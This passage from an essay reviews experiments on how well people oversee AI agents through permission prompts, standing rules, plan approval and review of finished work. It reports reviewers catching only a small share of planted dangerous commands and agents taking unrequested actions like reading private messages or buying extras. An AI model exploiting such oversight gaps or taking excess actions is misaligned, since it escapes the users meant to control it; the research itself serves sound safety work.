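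An agent's owner could easily fall into the same habit. She checks the amount and the card for an £84 refund for the kettle, then approves it without asking whether the agent will also close the customer's account. A prompt that listed every change the agent was about to make might help more than asking for her consent more often, which wouldn't help much, because Olson and Sarter traced the misses partly to poor feedback from the automation and partly to the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do next.

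Layout also affects whether people notice errors. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page that revealed an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that high trust in air traffic control was unsurprisingly associated with poor detection. Low trust in the automation was too, although one might have expected suspicious pilots to look harder.

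The pilot study is the strongest evidence in this section that people can consent to an action without noticing its problems, since it tested professionals on realistic work. No group of pilots let the automation act and then checked the result, so the study can't show that a veto would have caught more. Checking against expectations is also a problem for vetoes. Every descent contained a conflict, so the pilots had far more to find than they would on an ordinary day.

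### Controllers who step in only for exceptions

Intervening only when problems arise has its own difficulties. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods studied a proposal to let aircraft choose their own routes, with air traffic controllers intervening only in exceptional cases. They briefed working controllers, pilots and dispatchers on the future system's rules and took them through simulated incidents, including radio failures, thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure.

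If the controllers stepped in early, they had little evidence to justify overriding the pilots, and they took on work that the new system was supposed to spare them. If they waited, they had better evidence but had to take over while the situation was getting worse. Computer alerts didn't solve this problem, because somebody had to set the threshold in advance and the alerts tended to trigger either too early or too late.

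Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as an exception. Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly in the process from a judgement that whoever is in charge is handling it badly. Two aircraft on converging paths are an anomaly, but the controller should leave them alone if both crews have seen it and are turning away. For the shop, a bounced payment is an anomaly, but the owner needs to step in only if the agent is handling it badly, which is much harder for an alert to detect than the bounced payment itself.

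Dekker and Woods also cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants. Supervisors there often let faults grow because they could not tell whether the control system was already correcting them, or whether stepping in would interfere with the correction. These studies describe the trade-off between v and r in people but do not quantify it.

### Predicted hazards and actual incidents

Hospitals provide a test of prediction that is closer to writing a standing rule. In failure mode and effects analysis, a method borrowed from engineering, a team maps a process step by step, lists how each step could fail, and scores the failures to decide which to tackle. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the lists of two teams that had analysed the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin with incident reports from the same English hospital trust.

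The hospitals' database held 22 relevant incidents, and 13 of them (59 percent) were of a type the teams had listed. Seven of the nine they had missed were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. The teams' scores for how likely each failure was bore little relation to the number of reports, and the teams rated most failures as fairly severe although staff had reported no harm or minor harm.

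The incidents dated from January 2006 to January 2009 and the teams met in 2009, so this was not strictly a forecast. Some team members might have heard of the incidents, which would inflate the 59 percent figure. Incident reports are also a poor record of what happens, because they contain only the errors that somebody noticed and reported. A team would therefore get no credit here for listing an error that went unnoticed.

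The scoring has a separate flaw. Teams multiply their ratings for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, each usually out of ten. A failure rated 3, 8 and 8 scores 192, and so does one rated 8, 3 and 8. Raising the severity by one point increases the first score to 256 but the second only to 216. Shebl and colleagues regard the multiplication as invalid because the ratings only put failures in order, and the distance between a 3 and a 4 has no fixed size. A team could therefore predict failures correctly but misjudge which ones to guard against.

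Different teams also predict different things. For *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues ran two workshops on the same day for a London service that monitors patients on the blood thinner warfarin. Each had five participants with matching backgrounds. One group spent two hours on structured "what if" questions and found 61 risks, while the other spent six hours on a version of failure mode analysis and found 72. Fewer than half of the risks on either list appeared on the other. Neither list overlapped much with what the service had learned from investigating earlier incidents, interviewing staff and holding board meetings.

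The low overlap means that no single list was close to complete. The predictions may still have been right, because a risk that has not yet caused an incident can be real, and Potts and colleagues judged that both workshops had raised important hazards. They recommend combining methods, as does the Joint Commission's *Combined Proactive Risk Assessment*, which cites a 2022 study in which predicted hazards and incident reports together revealed more than either did alone. For the shop owner, that would mean rewriting her standing rules after reading the log.

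### Knowing how it turned out

An overseer who reviews an action afterwards has the advantage that she may know what happened, but that knowledge also distorts her judgement of whether anyone could have foreseen it.

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate the chances of four possible outcomes. Those who didn't know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34 percent. Those told that the British had won put it at about 57 percent, although they were supposed to ignore this and judge from the same passage. People told that a different outcome had occurred also rated that outcome as likelier. Most were unaware that the information had influenced them, and participants in further experiments overestimated what they and others would have known without it.

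This is hindsight bias, and it has held up well. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) pooled 95 studies and found a modest but consistent average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated one of Fischhoff's original experiments with a preregistered plan and found the bias again.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested hindsight bias with a comparison much like the one between approval and veto. Some participants decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Others learned that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, and decided whether it had been negligent. Only 24 percent of the first group thought the precaution worthwhile, but 57 percent of the second found the city negligent.

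A related error is judging a decision by its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, described medical decisions and gambles to students and varied only how they turned out. The students rated the same decision as better thought out when it had ended well, even though they understood that they had all the information the decision-maker had. Those who were asked said outcomes shouldn't count. Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated the first of these experiments online with nearly 700 people and again found a clear effect.

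Neither bias makes an overseer worse at spotting harm that is already apparent. If the £84 went to a thief, the owner needs to get it back, whatever she thinks of the agent's reasoning. But the biases can distort the lessons she draws. Suppose the agent pays two claims without checking the photographs, and one customer turns out to be honest. Outcome bias will tempt her to approve of the payment to the honest customer, although the agent was just lucky. She may also tighten her rules after a fraud that no sensible check would have caught. The same distortion could affect hindsight feedback in training.

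### Errors that seldom occur

People also miss things because they rarely find any. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background, a little like screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one image in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

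Some of those misses were slips. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous response and found that most of the extra misses disappeared, which suggests that searchers had got used to pressing "no" and noticed the target a moment too late. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used harder images and found that people who could correct themselves still missed many rare targets. A short period for undoing a decision would therefore help with hasty clicks, but less with errors the reviewer never saw.

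Professionals show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped test mammograms into the ordinary workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a session where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12 percent.

In the shop, two bad refunds in forty make 5 percent, and if the agent improves, its errors will become rarer and so probably harder to catch. This affects log reading and permission prompts equally, unless one of them filters out the routine cases first, because the owner otherwise sees the same refunds either way. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn of approval fatigue among users of agents and suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether overseers are still paying attention.

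### Imagining that the plan has already failed

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem, in which a team imagines before starting a project that the project has failed badly, and everyone writes down why. The idea is that if people explain the past more easily than they foresee the future, they might predict better by pretending that the future has already happened.

Advocates usually cite *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989), whose experiments varied whether an event lay in the past or the future and, separately, whether it was certain or merely possible. People who took the event as certain gave longer explanations with more concrete episodes. Placing it in the past made no difference by itself. The researchers counted and classified the reasons people gave but did not check them against later events. The study therefore doesn't support Klein's 2007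 claim that it showed a 30 percent improvement in people's ability to correctly identify the reasons for future outcomes.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem by giving 178 people a plan for handling a flu epidemic at a university and measuring their confidence in it before and after they reviewed it. The premortem lowered confidence more than listing pros and cons or simply criticising the plan did. That could be useful in a team that is too attached to its plan. But the plan was never carried out, so nobody knows whether the lower confidence was more accurate.

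Lowering confidence helps only people who start out too confident. Participants in the dot experiment were overconfident, while those in the patch experiment were underconfident, especially when they predicted rather than looked back. A premortem might have helped the first group but made the second even more underconfident. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found in *Reasons for Confidence* that people's confidence matched their accuracy better after they wrote down reasons against their chosen answers to general-knowledge questions. This supports looking for objections, but those people were judging answers they had already chosen, not plans that had yet to unfold.

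People can list more reasons a plan might fail without foreseeing more of the failures that actually happen. Suppose the shop owner reviews a plan in the ordinary way and lists ten things that could go wrong. Four things later go wrong, two of which were on her list. With a premortem, she would have listed three more. If those three never happen, she has still foreseen only two of the four failures, and she has three more precautions to pay for. The hospital teams also produced long lists that left out missed doses.

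In a proper trial, some teams would do a premortem and others an ordinary review of the same plans. Researchers would then let the plans run and count how many of the failures each team had predicted and how many of its predicted failures never happened. They would also record which plans each team would have stopped, because a premortem that makes people equally nervous about good and bad plans doesn't help someone decide whether to approve one.

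## Experiments on approving rules, plans and actions before they run

Four recent experiments on standing rules, plans and permission prompts put people in charge of an AI agent and recorded what they let it do. In one experiment, people who answered a prompt before every action stopped about 60 percent of the actions nobody had asked for. But in another, people stopped 14 percent of commands that were plainly dangerous.

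### Standing rules mostly set to "ask"

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a professional software background supervised a simulated assistant through one day. The assistant sorted an inbox, got its user to the airport and finished planning the trip. The day's goals required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were excess actions, which went beyond what the user had requested. For instance, the assistant tried to buy a lounge pass and to read private messages.

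One group of 34 people answered a permission prompt before every action. A second group of 44 answered prompts only for actions that an AI model had selected. The model had reviewed all 18 actions before the study began and selected ten for the person to review, including all seven excess actions. The other eight ran without a prompt.

The remaining 35 people started by writing standing rules. They chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never act for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Five routine actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

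| | Prompt before every action | Automated review, then prompts | User-written rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time on decisions, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least. After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan estimates that their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that had to approve each action (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 32 points). It was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the required actions went ahead in every group, so the groups that blocked more weren't just refusing everything.

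The 53.9 percent in the middle column is also a human detection rate. The automated reviewer blocked nothing by itself and passed every excess action to a person, and the people in this group saw fewer prompts.

Participants left most decisions until an action came up. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "go ahead", and 16 of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. As a result, 199 of the 245 excess actions came back to them as permission prompts, and they approved 133. Only 15 others ran automatically under a permissive rule, for a total of 148.

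If the rule-writers had answered the assistant's prompts as strictly as the first group judged the same actions, they would have blocked about 61 percent of the excess actions, roughly the same as that group. Almost all of the shortfall therefore came from their answers to the prompts rather than from the rules themselves.

Yan's data don't show why the rule-writers approved so much more. Part of the difference arose because ten people had forbidden the assistant to read private information at all, so the strictest participants never saw those prompts. That doesn't explain all of it, because even counting everyone, the assistant read private messages for 19 of the 35 rule-writers, compared with 12 of the 34 people who were asked to approve each action. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risky cases, but their ratings give no sign of this, since participants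 in all three groups felt about equally in control.

Assignment to groups was also not fully random, because Yan first assigned people at random and then recruited more for the rule-writing group alone, to bring its size closer to the others. That could have distorted the comparison if the later recruits were more permissive. But among the 94 people from the random phase, the rule-writers were 25 points behind the per-action group, a slightly larger gap than in the full sample. Only 16 of those 94 had written rules, so this estimate is less precise.

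### When approving an excess action is reasonable

People welcomed some of the excess actions they approved, so counting every one as a failure of oversight is too harsh. For example, most were happy for the assistant to call the airport and confirm the flight, though nobody had asked it to.

| Excess action | Approved, prompt before every action | Approved, user-written rules set to "ask" |
| --- | --- | --- |
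| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |

Someone who approves the call or the insurance may want it, so Yan distinguishes whether the task required an action from whether the person wanted it. The blocking rates are based only on whether the task required the action. Excluding only the phone call would raise the per-action group's rate from 60 to 68 percent.

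But some of the approvals contradict what the same people had said minutes earlier. Before the simulated day, everyone answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own, several about unrequested actions like those in the table. Rule-writers later saw 56 prompts for actions that matched something they had said the assistant should never do, and they approved 24. They may have reconsidered when they saw the concrete case, or may have clicked without much thought.

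Choosing "ask" was often sensible too. Three of the four categories mixed required and excess actions, and a flat ban on spending would have blocked the user's ride to the airport. No required action involved the fourth category, private information, so a ban there would have blocked only two excess actions. Still, 23 of 35 people chose "ask" for it, and they could not have known that they would never need an exception.

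Yan suggests narrower rules, such as ones based on the recipient, amount or purpose. The software could propose them after a person had approved the same kind of action several times. Limiting the amount would not have helped much in this experiment, because both excess purchases were cheaper than the ride that the task required. A limit like the refund shop's £50 would have let all three through. The excess purchases differed from the ride in purpose, which is harder to write into a rule.

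A firm rule also needs software that recognises the actions it covers. Yan built a program in which an AI model sorts tools into categories by their names and descriptions, and tested it on 120 hand-labelled tools. With simulated "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14 percent of the tools in a forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4 percent of the others. The experiment with people used hand-checked categories, so in real use the tools the program missed would get through in addition to any that people approved.

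### Plans that looked fine

A plan is more specific than a standing rule because it describes one piece of work. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four strategies for overseeing an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person was involved. The agent took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but once such an action was visible, people using those strategies had no comparable advantage in correcting it.

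In terms of the earlier model, planning seems to have lowered p, the chance of a harmful action, more than it raised the overseer's detection rate. That is still useful, but owners shouldn't expect approving a plan to make them better at spotting harmful actions later.

According to Chen and colleagues, having the controls was not enough to make people step in; it also depended partly on whether they recognised a risky moment as one that called for their judgement. The pilots who consented to a descent without noticing what else the automation would change had a similar problem. With only 48 people and four strategies, the estimated differences between strategies are probably imprecise. They also don't show whether the plan steered the agent or the people improved the plan.

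An earlier experiment comes closer to separating those two explanations, because its agent always worked from a plan and only some participants could change it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and booking flights. The agent wrote a numbered plan and then carried it out one action at a time. About half of the participants could edit the plan. Independently of that, about half could check each action before it ran and approve, comment on or replace it. After seeing a result, they could also ask the agent to try again.

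The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old in 2025, so its success rates are only of historical interest. The findings on how people treated its plans are more likely to apply to newer agents.

| Share of tasks carried out correctly | Agent acts alone | Person checks each action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan left as written | 54% | 53% |
| Person can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

None of these overall differences was statistically significant. The averages obscure effects in both directions, because the researchers chose three tasks where the agent's plan was flawed and three where it was sound.

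In the currency task, editing the plan before it ran was the only way to get the right result. The user wanted two trades, but the plan put both into a single step, and the agent could take only one action per step, so it always skipped one trade. Nobody who had to accept the plan as written got the task right, however carefully they watched the actions, because by then they could no longer add a step. Of those who could edit the plan, only 10 to 13 percent succeeded, even though they had received instructions on splitting a step in two.

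Editing did harm when the plan was already sound. For the alarm task, it lowered average plan quality from 5 out of 5 to 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other. Success fell from 95 to 75 percent when the agent then acted alone, and from 89 to 82 percent when the person also checked its actions. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, and they deleted steps more than twice as often as they added them. When an overseer feels obliged to improve a good plan, the edits are something like false alarms. The loss of 7 to 20 percentage points on the alarm task was comparable to the 10 to 13 points that editing gained on the currency task.

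Checking single actions helped significantly on only one of six tasks, planning a trip to Japan. The agent's plan for that task was fine, but it tended to pick an itinerary that conflicted with the request. Letting participants check its actions raised the success rate from 6 to 23 percent. He and colleagues conclude that involvement during execution brings steadier benefits than involvement in planning, though this single result is weak support for that. It does fit the more basic point that approving a plan can't catch errors that arise later. Among 717 runs that started from a sound plan, 235 still failed, about half of them because the agent filled in a wrong detail such as a date or an amount.

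He and colleagues also asked whether people trusted each plan. Among participants who had to take the plans as written, between 3 and 21 percent distrusted a flawed plan, depending on the task and group, and between 3 and 19 percent distrusted a sound one. Across all participants, the correlation between trust in a plan and its quality was 0.06. People trusted most plans whatever their quality, and one participant reported leaving them mostly unchanged because "they looked fine".

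The study scored a judgement as calibrated if the person trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. Three of the six plans were sound, so someone who trusted every plan would have scored 50 percent. Participants who couldn't edit the plans averaged 50 or 51. Participants also judged whether the execution would give a correct outcome, and averaged 64 percent, compared with about 52 for trusting everything. This is a small piece of evidence that v exceeds a for the same people on the same tasks. Unlike any of the confidence experiments in psychology, the study had people judge an agent's work.

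Taking part in planning or execution didn't improve either score. It did make people less confident, as premortems do, and the work more demanding.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

The permission prompt is an overseer's last chance to approve an action in advance. For a long time, Claude Code, a programming agent sold by the AI company Anthropic, asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) attributes approval fatigue to the constant clicking. The company later commissioned an experiment to measure how much people catch.

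For the test in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because only the text on the screen had changed.

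Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. Anthropic's automated check, an AI model that reviews actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused.

Those six cases show how little a second check can add. Requiring approval from both the tester and the software would have stopped 943 commands, raising the detection rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. If the testers' misses had been independent of the software's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the software missed, rather than six. Those commands were apparently harder for people to catch as well, and the same kind of overlap made two checks by the same shop owner so disappointing in the model.

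The test also measured approval fatigue. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Turan's simulation had assumed a reviewer who begins perfect and never falls below 20 percent, whereas these testers were below 20 percent from the start. Even if they had stayed as alert as they were early in a session, they would still have approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands. Spreading prompts out or limiting their number could therefore recover only a small part of what people miss.

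The decline may have causes besides tiredness. Someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. Rest won't change that expectation, but planting known errors, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest, might. Testers who click quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, in which case part of the drop reflects who was still answering prompts by then. Two data points aren't enough to separate these explanations, or to show whether vigilance falls steadily or collapses after a certain number of prompts.

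### How far to trust the 14 percent

The artificial setting probably lowered the figure. Testers worked in an environment made for the study and had no code of their own to lose. A programmer may reasonably approve a command that would erase files in a throwaway project, and someone whose job is to finish a session has a reason to keep approving commands. On the other hand, people tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated. It is hard to say which effect is larger, but having nothing to lose seems the more serious problem, because it can make approving a destructive command the right decision.

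Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published the figures when it announced that automated review would become the default for most of its subscribers. Before the data was published, Cat Wu of Anthropic had said that the risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quoted her when he discussed the results in August 2026. Wu may only have seen the results already. The counts are simple, though, and an outside vendor recorded the testers' answers.

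A better reason for caution is that the size of the gap depends on which dangerous commands the study used. Choosing commands that the software recognises easily would widen it. Another reason is that the head-to-head comparison reports only detection, not how often each side refused harmless commands in the same sessions.

Even so, a gap of 75 percentage points is too large for these objections to reverse easily. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, and 13.6 percent shouldn't be treated as a general detection rate for human reviewers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice is compatible with the low detection rate, because choosing to inspect one important change is a different task from answering the fifty-first prompt of the day.

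### Why the two detection rates differ so much

Yan's first group and Anthropic's testers both answered prompts about single actions, but Yan's group blocked about 60 percent of what it was supposed to stop, while the testers blocked 14 percent. Fatigue can explain little of this difference, because the testers caught only 17 percent even early in their sessions and Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts.

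The wording of approval prompts probably matters a great deal. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language by its consequence, such as "read your private messages" or "permanently delete an old work timesheet", and hid technical names behind an icon. Someone approving a shell command, by contrast, has to work out what it would do to which files. Participants who had to decide on every action allowed the public post least often and the harmless phone call most often, which suggests that they understood what they were approving.

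Unwanted actions were common in Yan's study and rare in Anthropic's. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were excess, while each of Anthropic's testers met one planted command, sometimes after dozens of ordinary ones. In the visual search experiments, people missed more than four times as many targets when targets became rare. However, Yan's data don't suggest that people were more alert when bad actions were more common. In one group, automated review removed eight harmless actions, so seven of the ten remaining prompts were for excess actions, and people blocked slightly fewer of them, though the difference could be due to chance. Rarity may start to matter only when bad actions are much scarcer than in either of Yan's groups.

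The two groups also had different tasks. Yan's participants only had to judge the assistant's actions, and the eight preliminary questions had just reminded them that an assistant might read their messages or spend their money without being asked. Anthropic's testers were in the middle of coding and had not been told that permission prompts mattered. The shop owner is more like the testers, since she answers prompts while running her shop.

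The professionals did far worse despite their expertise, which may have helped them read commands but also taught them that prompts are nearly always routine. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, participants with more experience of automated assistants were also slightly worse at judging whether the agent had carried out a task correctly, though the correlation was weak (about −0.2). Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said their attention to agents depended on risk, task complexity, trust in the agent and time pressure. They tended to supervise less closely as their confidence grew. These self-reports can't show whether practitioners did so at the right moments.

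Nobody risked anything real in either study, but the stakes may have felt higher to Yan's participants, because it is easier to imagine a stranger reading your messages than to worry about files in a test project. The "errors" in Yan's study were also milder, and some approvals expressed a legitimate preference. Yan's 60 percent therefore probably understates how often people stopped things they didn't want, and correcting for that would widen the gap between the studies.

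No experiment has varied these factors separately. A researcher could show two groups of programmers the same harmful actions, written as raw commands for one group and as plain descriptions for the other, and vary how many harmless prompts came first. Measuring how often each group refused harmless actions would show whether clearer wording improves people's judgement or only makes them more suspicious.

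The answer could decide which method the refund shop should use. In the earlier model, the owner caught 60 percent of bad refunds in the log. If her prompts worked as well as those in Yan's first group, she would also catch about 60 percent at the prompts, and vetoing afterwards could never prevent more harm than approving in advance. If she caught only 13.6 percent at the prompts, vetoing would prevent more harm whenever the shop could recover more than about 23 percent of the harm. This assumes she would still catch 60 percent in the log if bad refunds were as rare as the planted commands. The radiologists' results suggest she wouldn't, since they missed 30 percent of cancers in their ordinary workload.

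## Experiments on reviewing an agent's finished work

The case for a later veto depends on people noticing more once they can see the result. In experiments where people reviewed an AI's finished work, they caught about 30 to 70 percent of the faulty results, depending on the task and the software, and were often confident about the ones they missed.

### A plausible answer about aquarium tickets

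Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Their agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and logs its plan, actions and screenshots. In the first study, participants gave it three tasks at once: put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Among the runs that finished, one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium answers were wrong. Participants could also edit the plan and take over the browser, so these counts reflect the work of both person and agent and don't isolate how often people caught the agent's errors.

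The family had two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old, and planned four visits. Suppose, with invented prices, that adults pay $40, the five-year-old pays a youth price of $30 and the two-year-old gets in free. Four visits then cost $440, so the family saves $140 if the passes cost $300. But in six runs the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. If the $30 were an estimate and the real price were $22, the family would save only $108. Someone who sees "$140" has no reason to suspect it's wrong, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal the error because the agent calculated correctly from its estimate.

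Only three of those six participants noticed the estimate, and none of them reached the correct answer. The agent had also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two people noticed that. A question at the start would have settled where the family lived. But nobody could have known to ask about the youth price until the agent failed to find it, so approving the plan wouldn't have caught that error.

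People usually check an agent's finished run by comparing it with what they expected. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), they look at the final screenshot first and go through the history only if something seems off. This works for a pizza order, because the customer knows what should be in the cart, but it works badly when someone asks the agent a question because they don't know the answer.

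Errors of this kind are also common outside the laboratory. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified reported failures of AI systems. In 114 of the 152 incidents involving less autonomous systems, the finished output contained an error but looked like a correct one. For example, Apple's AI condensed BBC News alerts about a darts semi-final into a notification that a player had won the championship, before the final was played.

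### Three ways to summarise a run

Full logs are long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried shortening them. In their second study, people returned to finished runs and judged whether each answer was correct, using one of three summaries. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main actions in order. The second was a short text with links to screenshots as citations. The third was a specification that listed the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick for each one completed, and the assumptions the agent had made.

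| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

These numbers alone aren't a fair basis for ranking the designs, because each design had its own three questions and some questions may have been easier. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study.

 

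When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". The flowchart, which emphasized the process most, had the lowest score on wrong answers.

### Faster and more confident

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the plain log with an interface that linked the specification to the full log. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with each interface. Half of the eight answers were wrong. The results are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

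| Outcome | Plain log | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Share of all judgements that were right | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence when people missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The small gain in accuracy seems to have come entirely from rejecting fewer right answers, not from catching more errors. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that they rejected two right answers with the plain log and none with the new interface. The intervals are wide, so the new interface may still improve detection. The rise in misplaced confidence is the only one of the three effects whose interval excludes zero, and it barely does.

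The ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers added them by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves. That probably helped them with both interfaces, but few people would redo the task at home.

*HANSEL* (2026) describes a different tool with similar results. It opens the web pages behind an agent's answer and highlights the relevant text. Fourteen people checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and corrected any they thought mistaken. When they ended with the right answer, they took 130 seconds on average with the tool and 168 without it. Their confidence was 6.1 out of 7 with the tool, compared with 4.8 without it. They submitted the right answer 82 percent of the time with the tool and 75 percent without it, but the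 difference was not statistically significant. When the agent's answer was wrong, they submitted the right one in 19 of 28 cases with the tool and 17 of 28 without it.

Both tools reduce the effort a veto takes, but neither study shows that they raise v in the earlier model. An owner who feels surer after a quick review might also stop looking sooner.

### Silent defects in code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted the errors themselves so they could trace where reviewing failed. Each of 36 people who knew some Python had a coding agent write six short functions. Participants had to run automatic tests before handing in the work, and they knew that the tests covered only basic behaviour. Two functions were correct, two had a silent defect that the tests missed, and two visibly failed the tests, with a comment that pointed to the problem.

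Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. For 34 of the 43 defects they did not fix, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

| What happened with the 43 unresolved defects | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| No check beyond the required tests | 6 |
| Only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
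| A check of a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 |
| A check that exposed the defect, which the person misread | 5 |
| The person recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

So people rarely skipped checking altogether. One task, similar to the refund shop's business, was to add up customers' charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this error. A test with an £84 charge and an £84 refund would, because the total should be zero.

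Nine of 12 people resolved that defect. Only one of 12 resolved a defect that made a scheduling function merge two classes when one began exactly as the other ended. Average confidence was above 4 for both tasks. The overall 39 percent therefore depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose, much as the 14 percent for dangerous commands depended on the choice of commands.

Time spent on a task was a better sign of success than confidence. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself. They also rated themselves more thorough when they succeeded. Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17 percent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

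### Checks that would pass either way

A check gives evidence about a defect only if its result would differ when the defect is present. Suppose 5 percent of refund functions ignore refunds. If a general test passes whether or not a function has this fault, the chance of the fault after a pass is still 5 percent, and running the test ten more times won't change that. Seeing that an agent followed a sensible process can be just as uninformative. For example, an agent working out the price of an aquarium visit would go to the aquarium's website, look up the prices and multiply by four whether it had found the youth price or guessed it.

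This also helps explain why two studies seem to conflict. The flowchart did badly in the second aquarium-style study, but a graph of the agent's steps helped people in *From Review to Reuse* (2026). In that study, twenty people reviewed finished office tasks, such as screening job applicants. They judged 7 of 23 runs correctly with only a chat window, and 15 of 23 when they also had the graph, which let them open each step and see its inputs and outputs.

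The graph helped most when the error was visible in its structure. In one task, the instructions had mixed up which articles should go to a chat channel and which to a spreadsheet, and the share of correct judgements rose from one in six to five in six with the graph. In another, the agent had accepted that a fictional town was in Europe. This error did not show in the graph, and the share rose only from two in six to three in six.

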